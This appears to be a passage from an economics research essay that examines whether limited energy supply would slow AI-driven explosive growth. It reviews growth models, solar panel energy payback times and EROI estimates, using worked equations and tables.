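Data centers could also use the existing grid better. Ostrovsky reports that the American grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts if data centers partly shut down at times of peak demand, cutting their yearly electricity use by 0.25 percent. AI data centers in the United States could need about 100 gigawatts by 2030. Few operators have cut their use at peak times so far because it is technically difficult.

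The 2026 energy crisis could eventually be a better test than any of these cases, because it affects oil and gas supplies to many countries at once. The IEA said its broader implications were still unknown.

### Weeks, years and decades

The cases fit together once they are sorted by how much time people had to respond.

| Time to respond | What people can change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to weeks | They can turn things off or start a generator | Firms without generators stop work during outages |
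| Months to a few years | They can switch suppliers, fuels and products | Germany used 20% less gas and lost at most about 2–3% of GDP |
| Decades | They can replace machines and invent better ones | American firms got 2.4 times as much from each unit of fossil energy in 2009 as in 1973 |

This is fairly reassuring for an ordinary economy. A shortage does the most damage at the start, when σ is lowest, and less as people adapt. The cost share is therefore a poor guide to a shortage's effects in the first few months, but a much better one over the following decades.

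However, none of these economies was growing by 30 percent a year. AI data centers have grown faster than that, but they are a small part of the economy and can draw on a grid built for other users. If the whole economy grew by 30 percent a year and energy supply didn't keep up, there would be a new shortage every year, and people would have to adapt to each one before the next began.

Energy efficiency in the United States rose by about a third between 1973 and 1981, when prices were high and political pressure to save energy was strong. This was the best American response on record, but it was far too slow to keep up with an economy growing by 30 percent a year, which would be about eight times as large after eight years. AI might speed up efficiency research, and a fast-growing economy would replace its old machines sooner. But unless efficiency improved many times faster than it did in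 the 1970s, most of the extra energy services would have to come from new supply.

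## How do models of AI-driven growth represent energy?

Most models of explosive growth do not represent energy separately. They describe how output funds more machines and AI workers, and assume, often implicitly, that there will be enough power to run them.

The mechanism fits in one equation. Let *X* be the economy's whole stock of machines and AI workers, *i* the fraction of output *Y* that people invest, and *δ* the fraction of the stock that wears out each year. The stock then grows at the rate

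*g*_X = *i* × *Y*/*X* − *δ*

Once machines no longer need people to use them, doubling *X* doubles *Y*, so *Y*/*X* stays constant and growth can continue at the same rate. If *X* produces output equal to its own value each year, people invest 35 percent of that output, and 5 percent of *X* wears out each year, the economy grows by 30 percent a year.

Today's capital is much less productive than that. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation, starts with $450 trillion of world capital and $110 trillion of yearly output, so *Y*/*X* is about 0.24. At the same rates of investment and wear, the capital stock would grow by less than 4 percent a year. Explosive growth therefore depends on AI workers that cost little compared with what they produce.

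Energy affects growth through *Y*/*X*. If output depends on both *X* and the energy supply *E*, so that *Y* = *F*(*X*, *E*), the equation becomes

*g*_X = *i* × *F*(*X*, *E*)/*X* − *δ*

If energy supply grows as fast as *X* and its cost doesn't rise, *Y*/*X* stays constant and energy drops out of the equation. Leaving energy out of a model means assuming both conditions hold. If energy supply grows more slowly than *X*, *Y*/*X* falls and the growth of *X* slows.

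The table shows how much this matters in the example above, using the CES function with a 5 percent energy share. Energy supply grows by 10 percent a year and energy efficiency doesn't improve.

| σ | Output growth in year 1 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% | 25% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 22% | 15% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 29% | 13% | 10% | 10% |

In all three cases, growth eventually falls to the growth rate of the energy supply. When σ is 1, this takes more than a century, so omitting energy adds little error to a twenty-year forecast. When σ is 0.25, omitting energy makes the forecast badly wrong within a decade.

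### Models that leave energy out

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, lists the typical inputs of growth models as capital, labor, human capital (people's skills and experience) and the level of technology, and does not include energy. The report's case for explosive growth depends on a feedback loop. Until about 1880, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke when families started having fewer children as they grew richer. AI could restore it, because output can pay for AI systems that produce more ideas and more output.

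Each new AI system also needs power. If energy were a complement and its supply grew slowly, output would still fund more chips, but owners couldn't power all of them, and the loop would weaken at that step.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops. In the first, progress in one field of research helps the others. In the second, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, meaning growth without limit in finite time. Scarce energy would mainly weaken the second loop by holding back output. It might do less harm to software research, which can get more out of chips that already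 have power.

Pascual Restrepo's 2025 model of an economy with AGI makes long-run output proportional to computing power, so energy matters only as an input to expanding computing. If chips needed energy in fixed proportion, output could grow no faster than the product of the energy supply and the computation done per unit of energy. If the energy supply grew by 10 percent a year and computation per unit of energy by 20 percent, output could still grow by 32 percent a year.

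Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2025) state more openly that they assume sufficient energy. If energy supply grew too slowly to meet demand, their growth paths would hold only until the shortage began.

### Electricity as part of an AI worker's price

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, include electricity in the cost of an AI worker. In one of their models, technology doesn't improve at all, and growth comes only from investing in AI workers and machines. Output grows by more than 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than

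$150,000 × *i*^(10/7)

where *i* is again the fraction of output that people invest. They put the cost at about $15,000. This assumes that AI software becomes as efficient as the human brain, which they take to perform about 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, an economy needs to invest 20 percent of its output, which is ordinary for a Western country.

Their estimate allows $30,000 for a chip (Nvidia's H100) and another $30,000 for the energy it uses over three years, so energy is half the cost of an AI worker. An economy that invested 40 percent of output could afford to pay about $40,500 per worker, so the price of energy could rise more than fourfold before growth fell below 30 percent. The energy allowance is also very generous, since the chip draws about 0.7 kilowatts, which costs less than $2,000 over three years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

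So a higher electricity price would hardly matter in this model. The amount of electricity is a bigger problem. At the 40 percent utilization Erdil and Besiroglu assume, one chip can run about 1.6 AI workers, so each worker needs roughly 0.44 kilowatts. An AI workforce as large as the human one, about 3.6 billion workers, would need nearly 1,600 gigawatts, more than two-fifths of the world's present electricity supply. Ten times as many would need over four times the present supply, before counting robots and cooling. Better chips would reduce these figures, but the figures would be ten times larger if a brain performs 10^16 operations a second, which is among the higher estimates.

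In the formula, an AI worker costs the same no matter how many are built, though Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that higher demand could raise the price of computation. If the energy supply grew slowly, the cost would rise as more AI workers were built, and the economy could meet the condition for explosive growth in its first years but not later.

### Building costs in place of an energy supply

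GATE, the most detailed of these models, has three parts. In the first, investment buys chips and funds research that improves chips and algorithms. The second converts computing power into labor. Training larger AI systems raises the share of tasks that AI can do, from 10 percent at the start to 100 percent, and running more copies of those systems adds digital workers. In the third, human and digital workers combine with capital to produce output, which an imaginary planner divides between consumption and investment. Tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so the tasks that AI can't yet do limit how much output grows when other tasks are automated.

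Epoch AI reported that growth during automation runs at 2 to 20 times the usual 3 percent a year, or 6 to 60 percent. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in the default run passes 20 percent when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI to do about 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

The default run also has growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They added three obstacles to growth: investors who are unsure how far automation will go, AI developers who capture only part of the value of their research, and workers who can't change jobs. With all three, growth is 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, but it still becomes explosive around full automation. They didn't test the effect of an energy shortage. Epoch AI describes the model's results as conditional forecasts that are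 more useful for their general pattern than for their numbers.

What limits the speed of investment in GATE is adjustment costs, the extra expense of building quickly. In the default settings of *GATE*, expanding ordinary capital at a rate of 30 percent a year costs 15 percent more than the same capital would cost if people built it slowly. For computing, the formula is much steeper:

cost = (1/8) × [(1 + 2*x*)⁴ − 1]

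Here *x* is the computing power added each year as a fraction of the existing stock, and the cost is a multiple of what that stock would cost at normal prices. Adding 30 percent costs about 2.3 times the normal price, and adding 100 percent costs ten times as much as normal.

These adjustment costs could represent some of the difficulty of getting power, such as queues for turbines and grid connections. But they depend on how fast the computing stock grows, whereas an energy shortage depends on how large that stock is relative to the power supply. If builders slowed down, adjustment costs would fall at once, but data centers that lacked power would still lack it. If the model included energy as a complement to computing, with a supply that expands slowly, each additional chip would be worth less, and the planner would invest less in computing and more in power stations.

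The difference would matter from the first year. In Potlogea and Ho's model, the planner's best choice for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, about a quarter of world output. If half of that paid for finished data centers at $40 billion per gigawatt, the data centers would need about 310 gigawatts, more than five times what all the world's data centers used in 2025. Steep adjustment costs mean the money would buy less than this, but the model includes no limit on the power available.

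*GATE* includes a physical limit on computing, based on the heat that chips give off. Usable computing power levels off at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, roughly what chips of the maximum possible efficiency could do with 1 percent of the energy that the Earth radiates each year. That 1 percent is about 100 times the energy people use today. The limit is too high to affect the early decades, and it stays the same whatever chips the economy has. With today's H100 chips, a thousandth of that computing power would take about 280 times the world's present energy use.

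Users can also add a fixed factor, *F*, to the production function:

*Y* = *A* × *T*^(1−*α*−*μ*) × *K*^*α* × *F*^*μ*

*T* is the combined work of people and AI, *K* is capital, and *α* is 0.35. *μ* is zero by default, which removes the fixed factor. Setting *μ* to 0.05 could represent a fixed energy supply, but only if σ is 1. Even at the highest setting of *μ*, 0.3, output still rises fivefold when work and capital rise tenfold.

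The GATE paper gives energy and electricity as an example of a constraint that adjustment costs don't fully capture, and proposes adding it later. GATE omits energy partly because it also omits technical progress outside AI. With such progress, growth could keep accelerating, and according to the paper, a workable model would then probably need limits on energy, heat and raw materials.

### Energy as a fixed factor

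In their survey of growth models with advanced AI, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek consider the case where a factor such as energy can't be accumulated. Such a factor stops growth from accelerating if production needs it and other inputs can't replace it well enough. Erdil and Besiroglu quantify how much of production would have to depend on fixed factors for this to happen.

In their model, output is *Y* = *A* × *K*^*d*, where *A* is technology and *K* now includes every accumulable input, AI workers as well as machines. A 1 percent increase in accumulable inputs raises output by *d* percent. Research improves technology, but ideas get harder to find. They estimate from American data that spending 1 percent more on research eventually raises *A* by about 0.32 percent.

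Suppose output rises by 1 percent, and the economy therefore puts 1 percent more into both research and accumulable inputs. Output then rises by another 0.32 percent from the research and *d* percent from the accumulable inputs. If these add up to more than 1 percent, which requires *d* to be above 0.68, each round of growth is bigger than the last and growth accelerates. If doubling every physical input doubles output, fixed factors must account for at least 32 percent of costs to prevent this acceleration.

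Energy accounts for about 5 percent of costs today. Even if its supply never grew, *d* would be about 0.95, well above the threshold. But when σ is below 1, energy's share rises as other inputs outgrow it, and *d* falls by the same amount. The next table shows the point at which energy alone reaches 32 percent of costs under the CES function.

| σ | Rise in other inputs relative to energy | Output per unit of energy at that point |
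|---|---|---|
| 1 | never reaches 32% | no limit |
| 0.75 | 715-fold | 262 times today's |
| 0.5 | 8.9-fold | 6.4 times today's |
| 0.25 | 2.1-fold | 1.9 times today's |

In the earlier example, where energy supply grows by 10 percent a year, this happens after about 16 years if σ is 0.5 and after about five years if σ is 0.25. It would happen sooner if research sped up the growth of other inputs, and later if research also improved energy efficiency faster than it improved everything else. The threshold of 0.68 is therefore a good test of whether growth can start to accelerate, but unless σ is close to 1, it is not a test of how long the acceleration will last.

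Erdil and Besiroglu also used history to estimate the chance of a bottleneck. Economic growth has sped up roughly thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and one bottleneck appeared in that time, slower population growth. From this they calculated a 40 percent chance that another would appear before growth sped up tenfold. This estimate is very rough because it is based on a single bottleneck. They thought the true chance was substantially lower, because *d* appears to be well above 0.68 today and because investment in AI workers could produce explosive growth for a while even without accelerating research.

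Their physical argument is that energy use and built-up land are both far below what the Earth could provide, so output could grow at least a hundredfold even without better efficiency. They conclude that this would permit explosive growth if the move to full automation took 20 years or less. A hundredfold increase spread evenly over 20 years is growth of 26 percent a year, slightly below their threshold of 30 percent, though growth could be faster in some of those years. More importantly, unused sunlight shows how large the energy supply could become, but the speed of growth depends on how quickly people can build the equipment to collect it.

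They judge it "unlikely" that fixed factors would block explosive growth. For energy, that judgment depends on assuming that investment can increase the supply, and elsewhere in the paper they do list energy with capital and computing as inputs of this kind. If they are right and the energy supply can grow by about 30 percent a year, σ hardly matters. If it can grow by only 10 percent a year, their judgment is still reasonable for the start of explosive growth but too optimistic about its later years. Overall, they think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AGI arrives.

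### A model with a fixed energy supply

Few growth models from 2026 include energy explicitly. *AI Development, Energy Markets, and Macroeconomy* (Asai and Takayanagi, 2026) does, using figures for Japan. In its model, households and the AI industry compete for a fixed amount of energy. The AI industry combines energy with capital, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.52 between them, and sells its services to the rest of the economy, where they can replace workers fairly easily.

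Asai and Takayanagi modeled an economy in which the AI industry becomes 100 times as productive, and compared the economy before the change with the economy after it had fully adjusted. GDP rose to 2.5 times its original level, while the price of energy rose nearly sevenfold. AI needed less energy for each task, but it became so cheap that people used far more of it and its total energy use rose, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Household welfare rose only 1.8-fold, partly because the economy had to invest more of its output. Labor's share of income fell from 55 to 31 percent.

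The rise in the energy price depends heavily on how well AI replaces workers. Raising the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers from 2.05 to 2.15 doubled the response of the energy price. Economists can't measure that elasticity nearly that precisely, so the sevenfold figure is only an illustration.

This model doesn't show that an economy can more than double on a fixed energy supply at little cost, because its hundredfold improvement applies to energy as well as capital. Each unit of energy in the AI industry therefore supports up to 100 times as many AI services as before. Without that gain, the fixed supply would cap AI services, however many chips the industry bought. The rest of industry uses no energy directly in the model, so factories and transport don't compete for it. And since the model compares two settled economies, it can't show how fast output would grow between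 them.

Limits on energy can also slow growth by raising the cost of new ideas. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) adds a cost of creating and checking knowledge that rises as ideas multiply, and gives energy limits as one reason for it. AI systems that need much more power might become less able to improve themselves. A low elasticity of substitution (σ) between energy and research would make the cost rise faster, but the model doesn't include energy supply, so it can't be used to calculate how fast.

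### Models that start from energy demand

Energy researchers, by contrast, usually take the growth of AI and the economy as given and ask how much electricity it will need. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) adds an AI computing industry to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), a long-term model of energy, the economy and climate, and runs scenarios for the United States to mid-century.

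The main calculation multiplies the amount of AI services by the electricity each unit needs. If services grow by 40 percent a year and the electricity per unit falls by 20 percent, demand grows by 12 percent, because 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12. If the electricity per unit fell by 30 percent instead, demand would shrink by 2 percent. Forecasts of AI's electricity use are therefore very sensitive to the difference between two large and uncertain rates.

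GCAM describes power stations and fuels in far more detail than any of the growth models. But it takes economic growth as given, so a power shortage can raise electricity prices without slowing growth. If energy complements other inputs and its supply grows slowly, modelers would have to account for the shortage's effect on output and investment, and their initial estimate of demand would be too high.

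*Power Hungry*, an IMF study by Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), also starts from projected demand, in this case data centers' electricity use up to 2030. U.S. electricity prices could rise by 8.6 percent if the country expanded renewable power and transmission lines only slowly. Bogmans and colleagues call the effects manageable. That conclusion applies to the projected growth of data centers and doesn't show what would happen if the whole economy tried to grow by 30 percent a year.

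In *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026), a government first decides how much renewable power to provide for AI, and a developer who knows that amount then chooses how capable to make its system. Achieving capability *x* takes *k* × *x*^(1+*α*) units of energy, where *k* is the energy per unit of computation and a higher *α* means that energy use rises faster with capability. If there isn't enough renewable power, fossil fuels supply the rest. When better AI is valuable enough and capability grows almost in proportion to computation, the developer builds the most capable system possible, largely regardless of energy costs.

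That result requires unlimited fossil power. Without it, capability couldn't exceed (*y*/*k*)^(1/(1+*α*)). If *α* were 1, halving the renewable supply would lower that maximum by 29 percent. Even if customers were willing to pay more, the maximum wouldn't rise until someone built more capacity. Gui and Dai study a single period, so their model doesn't show how quickly that capacity would be built.

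The simplest approach is to extrapolate energy demand until it reaches a physical limit. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) start with AI using 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and raise its demand by 15 percent a year. They expect AI to use as much electricity as all other uses combined by about 2050. That date fits their starting figures only if other demand hardly grows. If other demand keeps growing at its recent 2.9 percent a year, the date is closer to 2058.

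Nachtrieb and Smith leave out prices and the rest of the economy, so demand in their model keeps rising at the same rate until the resource runs out. Growth models that omit energy make the opposite mistake. If power stations took a long time to build, growth would slow well before people had used up the resource. To estimate how much growth would slow, a model has to include both investment of output in new energy supply and the limit that energy supply puts on output, as Lemoine's does with solar panels.

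## What changes if machines can build the energy supply?

To study how investment in energy supply affects growth, Lemoine (2025), in *Climbing the Energy Ladder*, adds energy to Solow's growth model:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.70 × *K*^0.25 × *E*^0.05

The exponents are roughly the American cost shares. People save a quarter of output and add it to the capital stock. Lemoine holds technology, *A*, constant for most of the analysis, so output per person can grow only if the energy supply allows it, which depends on how people obtain energy.

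### Four kinds of energy

Lemoine calls biomass, such as wood and crops, a harvested resource. People gather it with labor and capital from a fixed area of land, *N*:

*E* = *q* × *L*_E^*a* × *K*_E^*b* × *N*^*c*

The exponents add up to one. As the population grows, each person has less land and therefore less energy. Output per person grows at the rate

(*g*_A − 0.05 × *c* × *g*_L) / (0.70 + 0.05 × (*a* + *c*))

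where *g*_A is the growth rate of technology and *g*_L that of population. Without technical progress, the rate is negative. If *c* is one half and population grows by 1 percent a year, technology must improve by 0.025 percent a year just to keep output per person constant. The drag would be larger in a society that spent more than 5 percent of its income on energy.

Opening a coal mine takes labor, capital and energy, and digging out the coal takes more labor and capital. A growing population can open and work more mines, so energy per person stays constant as long as coal discoveries keep up. Output per person also stays constant. It can't rise without technical progress, because 1 percent more capital and energy per person adds only 0.3 percent to output, which is too little to supply the next 1 percent.

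Oil and gas are tapped resources, which flow under their own pressure once a well is drilled. More workers can't get more out of an existing well, so increasing the supply requires drilling new ones. Output per person can again stay constant. But if energy, labor and capital are complements in drilling (σ below 1) and wells yield too little, maintaining the supply would take more energy than all the wells produce. Output per person then declines, by 0.03 percent a year in Lemoine's simulation. If σ is above 1 and wells are very productive, drillers use up deposits faster than they find them, and output per person falls by about 0.3 percent a year.

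Solar panels are a manufactured resource. Like wells, they deliver energy for years without further work, but there are no deposits to run out of. If *S* is the stock of panels and *δ*_S the fraction of it lost to wear each year, then

yearly change in *S* = *F*(*L*_S, *K*_S, *E*_S) − *δ*_S × *S*

*E* = *q* × *S*

*F* is a CES function that gives the number of new panels. With σ at 1 in panel-making, output per person is constant, and with σ below 1 it can decline as in the oil economy. But if σ is above 1 and panels yield enough energy, energy gradually replaces workers and machines in the panel factories. The number of new panels is then proportional to the energy supply, and energy per person can grow forever at the rate

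*p* × *q* × *κ*^(σ/(σ−1)) − (*ρ* + *δ*_S)

Here *p* is how effectively energy makes panels, *κ* is energy's weight in panel-making, and *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future.

Lemoine simulated this case with σ = 2, *κ* = 0.5, *ρ* = 1.52 percent and *δ*_S = 0.5 percent. The simulation set *p* × *q* at 0.218, twice the minimum needed for growth. This value was chosen for illustration and is not an estimate for real panels. The formula gives growth in energy per person of 0.218 × 0.25 − 0.0202, or 3.4 percent a year. Output per person grows at only 0.05/(0.05 + 0.70), or one-fifteenth, of that rate, about 0.23 percent a year. After a century, people would each have about 30 times as much energy but produce about a quarter more.

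A σ above 1 in panel-making is also hard to believe, since it means a factory could make panels from energy alone. Robots are a more plausible way to get the same result.

### Robots that build panels and robots

Suppose robots and energy produce both panels and more robots. Let *R* be the stock of robots. With the subscript S for inputs that go into panels and R for inputs that go into robots, the equations are

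yearly change in *S* = *p* × *R*_S^*κ*_R × *E*_S^*κ*_E − *δ*_S × *S*

yearly change in *R* = *m* × *R*_R^*β*_R × *E*_R^*β*_E − *δ*_R × *R*

The exponents in each equation add up to one, so both are Cobb–Douglas functions. As before, energy supply is *q* × *S*.

Robots can't keep multiplying if their energy supply is fixed. If robots and energy each have an exponent of one half in production, 100 times as many robots sharing the same energy would build only ten times as many new robots a year. Each robot would contribute a tenth as much as before, and eventually the new robots would only replace those that wore out. Lemoine points out that earlier research on robots and growth generally ignored the energy robots need.

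If the robots also build panels, both stocks can grow at the same rate. Twice as many robots with twice as much energy can build twice as many panels and twice as many robots, so the returns don't diminish. Growth in energy per person then requires

*p* × *q* > [(*ρ* + *δ*_S)/*κ*_E] × { [*κ*_E*β*_R/(*κ*_R*β*_E)] × [(*ρ* + *δ*_R)/(*β*_R*m*)]^(1/*β*_E) }^*κ*_R

The left side measures how productive energy is in making more energy. The required value is lower if robots are better at building robots (a higher *m*) and if panels and robots last longer.

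The condition becomes simpler if all the exponents are one half. Let *G* be the rate at which both stocks would grow if nothing wore out and people reinvested all their robots and energy in the best proportions. *G* equals half the square root of *p* × *q* × *m*, and the growth rate of energy and robots per person, *g*, solves

(*g* + *ρ* + *δ*_S) × (*g* + *ρ* + *δ*_R) = *G*²

With Lemoine's values for panels, and if 10 percent of the robot stock is lost each year, *g* is positive when *G* is above 4.8 percent. For *g* to reach 30 percent, *G* must be about 36 percent.

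Even then, output per person would grow by only 2 percent a year, one-fifteenth of 30 percent, because in Lemoine's model people still do all the work in final production. The 2 percent figure also assumes that σ is 1 in final production. If σ were below 1, output per person would eventually stop growing, however much energy the robots supplied.

So panel-building robots don't produce explosive growth by themselves. But if robots or AI workers also replaced people in final production, every input could grow at rate *g*, and output would grow at that rate too, whatever the value of σ.

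The first robots and panels would have to run on energy from existing sources. In an earlier draft, Lemoine argued that past energy transitions also depended on existing sources. A society living on wood may have been too poor to develop oil drilling or solar cells, but it could mine coal where it lay near the surface. Coal then made people rich enough to develop oil, and oil made them rich enough to develop solar power.

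### How payback time limits growth

Energy analysts use two measures of how productive energy is in making energy. Energy return on energy invested (EROI) is the energy a system delivers over its life divided by the energy people spend to obtain it. Energy payback time is how long the system needs to produce the energy that went into building it. If a panel's yearly output is constant and nearly all the energy spent on it goes into building it, then

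EROI = lifetime / payback time

A panel that lasts 30 years and has an energy payback time of two years has an EROI of 15. A dam with the same payback time that lasts 90 years has an EROI of 45. But the two are about equally good for an economy trying to grow quickly, since both return the energy invested in them after two years.

Let *P* be the payback time in years and *f* the fraction of all energy that goes into building panels. Those panels will add *f*/*P* times the present energy supply. If they start working the following year, the energy supply grows at the rate

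*g*_E = *f*/*P* − *δ*_S

Even if people used all their energy to build panels, the supply couldn't grow faster than 1/*P* − *δ*_S.

Carbon Commentary's *Solar panels now pay back the energy used to make them* (2016) reports that a complete solar installation made in 2017 takes about 1.2 years to return the energy used to make it, down from 2.8 years a decade earlier. These figures count each unit of electricity as the larger amount of fuel energy a power station would use to generate it. That is reasonable while panels replace such power stations, but may not be in an economy that runs entirely on solar power.

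The installation takes 15.8 megajoules of energy per watt of capacity, or about 4,400 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt. A kilowatt of panels produces 1,825 kilowatt-hours a year in southern California and 1,277 in Seattle, according to *The Economic Impacts of Clean Power* (Arkolakis and Walsh, 2024). If one unit of electricity replaced only one unit of fuel, payback would take 2.4 years in California and 3.4 in Seattle. The true payback time for an all-solar economy probably lies between 1.2 years and these figures, depending on how much of the energy used to make panels is already electricity. Newer panels probably take less energy to make.

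The table uses Lemoine's figure of 0.5 percent for yearly wear, which suits a fast-growing economy because nearly all its panels are new.

| Payback time | Share of energy needed for 3% growth | Share needed for 30% growth | Fastest possible growth of energy supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 2% | 15% | about 200% |
| 1.2 years | 4% | 37% | 83% |
| 2.4 years | 8% | 73% | 41% |
| 3.4 years | 12% | impossible | 29% |

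Energy payback time hardly matters in an ordinary economy, but at 30 percent growth a difference of a year or two determines whether any energy is left for other uses.

The solar industry has already grown faster than this limit. *New research suggests PV industry is a net electricity producer* (pv magazine, 2013) reports estimates by Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford University that making and installing panels around 2008 took 75 percent more energy than all existing panels produced, and that the industry probably became a net producer in 2012. The formula gives a similar date. Solar production had been growing by about 45 percent a year. With a payback time of 2.8 years, that growth uses 0.45 × 2.8 = 1.26 times the energy the panels produce. With the two-year payback time of around 2012, it uses 0.9 times.

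The industry could run this deficit because other power stations made up the difference. An automated economy could also run one at first, while solar power is a small part of its supply.

Panels also need factories, mines and trucks, which take energy and time to build. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* therefore defines a payback time for each sector that counts everything the sector uses, directly or indirectly. It derives a limit on the growth of a whole automated economy in the same way.

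### The net energy cliff

Many biophysical economists worry about EROI even without fast growth. If an economy isn't growing and its EROI is constant, the fraction of its energy left for uses other than producing energy is 1 − 1/EROI. A fall in EROI from 50 to 10 lowers that fraction only from 98 to 90 percent. But at an EROI of 5 it is 80 percent, at 2 it is 50 percent, and at 1 it is zero. Analysts call this steepening drop the net energy cliff. They fear that the world is approaching it because the EROI of fossil fuels has declined and that of renewable energy may be lower still.

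Lemoine lists differing estimates of the minimum EROI a society needs. Charles Hall and colleagues suggested 5 in 2009, and Hall and Kent Klitgaard later said it was probably around 10. Florian Fizaine and Victor Court put it at 11, while Adam Brandt gives a range of 1.1 to 15.

The EROI estimate of 11 comes from Fizaine and Court's finding that the American economy stopped growing when energy spending exceeded about 11 percent of GDP. But energy was expensive in the 1970s mainly because exporters restricted supply, not because oil had become much harder to extract. Recessions during such restrictions don't show how an economy would cope with a gradual fall in EROI.

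The range is wide partly because the arithmetic has no sharp threshold above 1. If EROI fell from 10 to 5, an economy would need 12.5 percent more energy in total to have the same amount left for other uses. If energy takes 5 percent of GDP and its cost per unit doesn't change, the extra energy would cost about 0.6 percent of GDP, which is a real loss but far from a collapse.

Lemoine's model supports the fear of a cliff in two cases, when oil wells or solar panels yield too little energy and energy complements the other inputs used to make them. In the model, EROI is a yearly measure:

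EROI = 1 + (yearly increase in energy supply)/(energy invested)

To keep energy per person constant, this figure must exceed 1 plus the rate of population growth, or 1.01 in the simulations. It isn't comparable with lifetime estimates such as 5 or 11. It also doesn't reliably show whether an economy is growing or declining. It was sometimes above 1.01 in a simulated economy that was declining, and it fell to about 1.05 in one where solar power was driving growth.

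To represent present-day panels, Lemoine sets the yearly measure to 7.75, which is a published estimate of solar power's lifetime EROI. With population growing by 1 percent a year, making panels then takes only 0.15 percent of all energy. With a lifetime EROI of 7.75, it would take about 13 percent, even if people only replaced old panels. The theoretical results don't depend on this choice, but the simulated output levels aren't a good guide to a real solar economy.

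### Does storage change the answer?

Estimates of solar power's EROI differ partly because some analysts count only the panels and others count everything needed to supply electricity at night and in winter. Two studies that Lemoine cites, by Ted Trainer and by Iñigo Capellán-Pérez and colleagues, put the EROI of a whole renewable energy system at around 5. Bjarne Steffen and colleagues, and Mark Diesendorf and Thomas Wiedmann, argue that the EROI of renewable energy is already fairly high and will rise as technology improves.

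An ordinary economy could run on solar power with either estimate of its EROI. A system with an EROI of 25 would use 4 percent of its energy to maintain itself, and one with an EROI of 5 would use 20 percent. But if both lasted 30 years, the first would take 1.2 years to produce as much energy as was used to build it, and the second would take 6 years. The energy supply could therefore grow by up to 83 percent a year in the first case and 16 percent in the second. Explosive growth based on solar power would fail if the lower estimate were right and technology didn't improve.

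Storage is a large part of the financial cost. In Arkolakis and Walsh's figures for the United States, a kilowatt of solar capacity with eight hours of batteries cost $2,145 in 2024, and the batteries made up about half of that. They expect the total to fall to $570 by 2040, including $160 for batteries. Automated factories could avoid some storage by running only in daylight, but their machines would then be idle the rest of the time, so the economy would need more machines.

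### Ending the drag from scarce fuel

Arkolakis and Walsh describe another way manufactured energy could speed up growth. They start from the model of Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, in which a fixed number of researchers can improve either energy efficiency or the productivity of capital and labor. When energy comes from a finite stock of fuel, people have to use less each year, so some researchers must keep improving efficiency.

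Arkolakis and Walsh replace the fuel with renewable capital, *K*_R, which produces energy in proportion to its size. The two parts of production are then *A* × *K*^*α*, for capital and labor, and *B* × *K*_R, for energy, where *B* is energy efficiency. For cost shares to stay constant, both parts must grow as fast as output. Both kinds of capital also grow at the rate of output, *g*, because people build them from output. This gives

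*g* = *g*_A + *α* × *g* = *g*_B + *g*

so *g*_B must be zero. Energy supply keeps up with output without any improvement in efficiency, and all the researchers can work on other things.

Arkolakis and Walsh use Hassler and colleagues' estimates to calculate that productivity growth could rise from 1 percent a year to between 1.2 and 1.4 percent. American output per worker would be 5 to 10.5 percent higher by 2040. Separately, they expect cheaper electricity to raise real wages by 2 to 3 percent.

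The faster productivity growth is less certain than the gain from cheaper electricity. It assumes that work on energy efficiency holds back other research, which, as noted earlier, Hassler and colleagues' data don't establish. The engineers who improve motors and furnaces might also be less useful elsewhere. But it matters more for explosive growth that energy becomes an accumulable input. The economy then doesn't need energy efficiency to improve by 30 percent a year, or at all, as long as people can keep building panels.

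### What the models leave out

In Lemoine's model, making solar panels requires only energy and either robots or labor and capital. Arkolakis and Walsh also leave out minerals, because they consider silicon and iron extremely abundant. But panels also contain copper and aluminum, which by Arkolakis and Walsh's own estimates cost more than the silicon. Lloyd and Forest (2010) found that a move to solar power would face severe material shortages before 2100 if electricity demand grew by 2 to 3.2 percent a year. Demand would grow 17-fold in 90 years at 3.2 percent a year, but in only 11 years at 30 percent. The study is old, and manufacturers can redesign panels to use less of a scarce material, but they would have far less time to do so in an explosively growing economy.

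Lemoine expects land to remain plentiful for a long time. Arkolakis and Walsh estimate that the United States uses about 2 percent of the electricity that solar panels on all its suitable land could supply. Electricity use would take over 130 years to reach that maximum if it grew by 3 percent a year, and 15 years if it grew by 30 percent.

The robots would also have to do much more than run panel factories. Arkolakis and Walsh expect land, labor and regulation to make up more than half the cost of a solar project by 2040, because panels and batteries are getting cheaper quickly. Robots could do the installation, but they couldn't make land cheaper or speed up permits.

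In Lemoine's model, new panels start producing energy immediately. In the United States, a solar plant typically takes 12 to 24 months to build after approval, and some projects wait up to five years for permission to connect to the grid. Waiting for approval uses little energy, but finished panels that sit unconnected delay the next round of investment. With a payback time of 1.2 years, a one-year delay between making panels and switching them on would lower the maximum growth rate of energy supply from 83 to 54 percent. The share of energy needed for 30 percent growth would rise from 37 to 48 percent.

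## How fast could an automated economy expand its energy supply?

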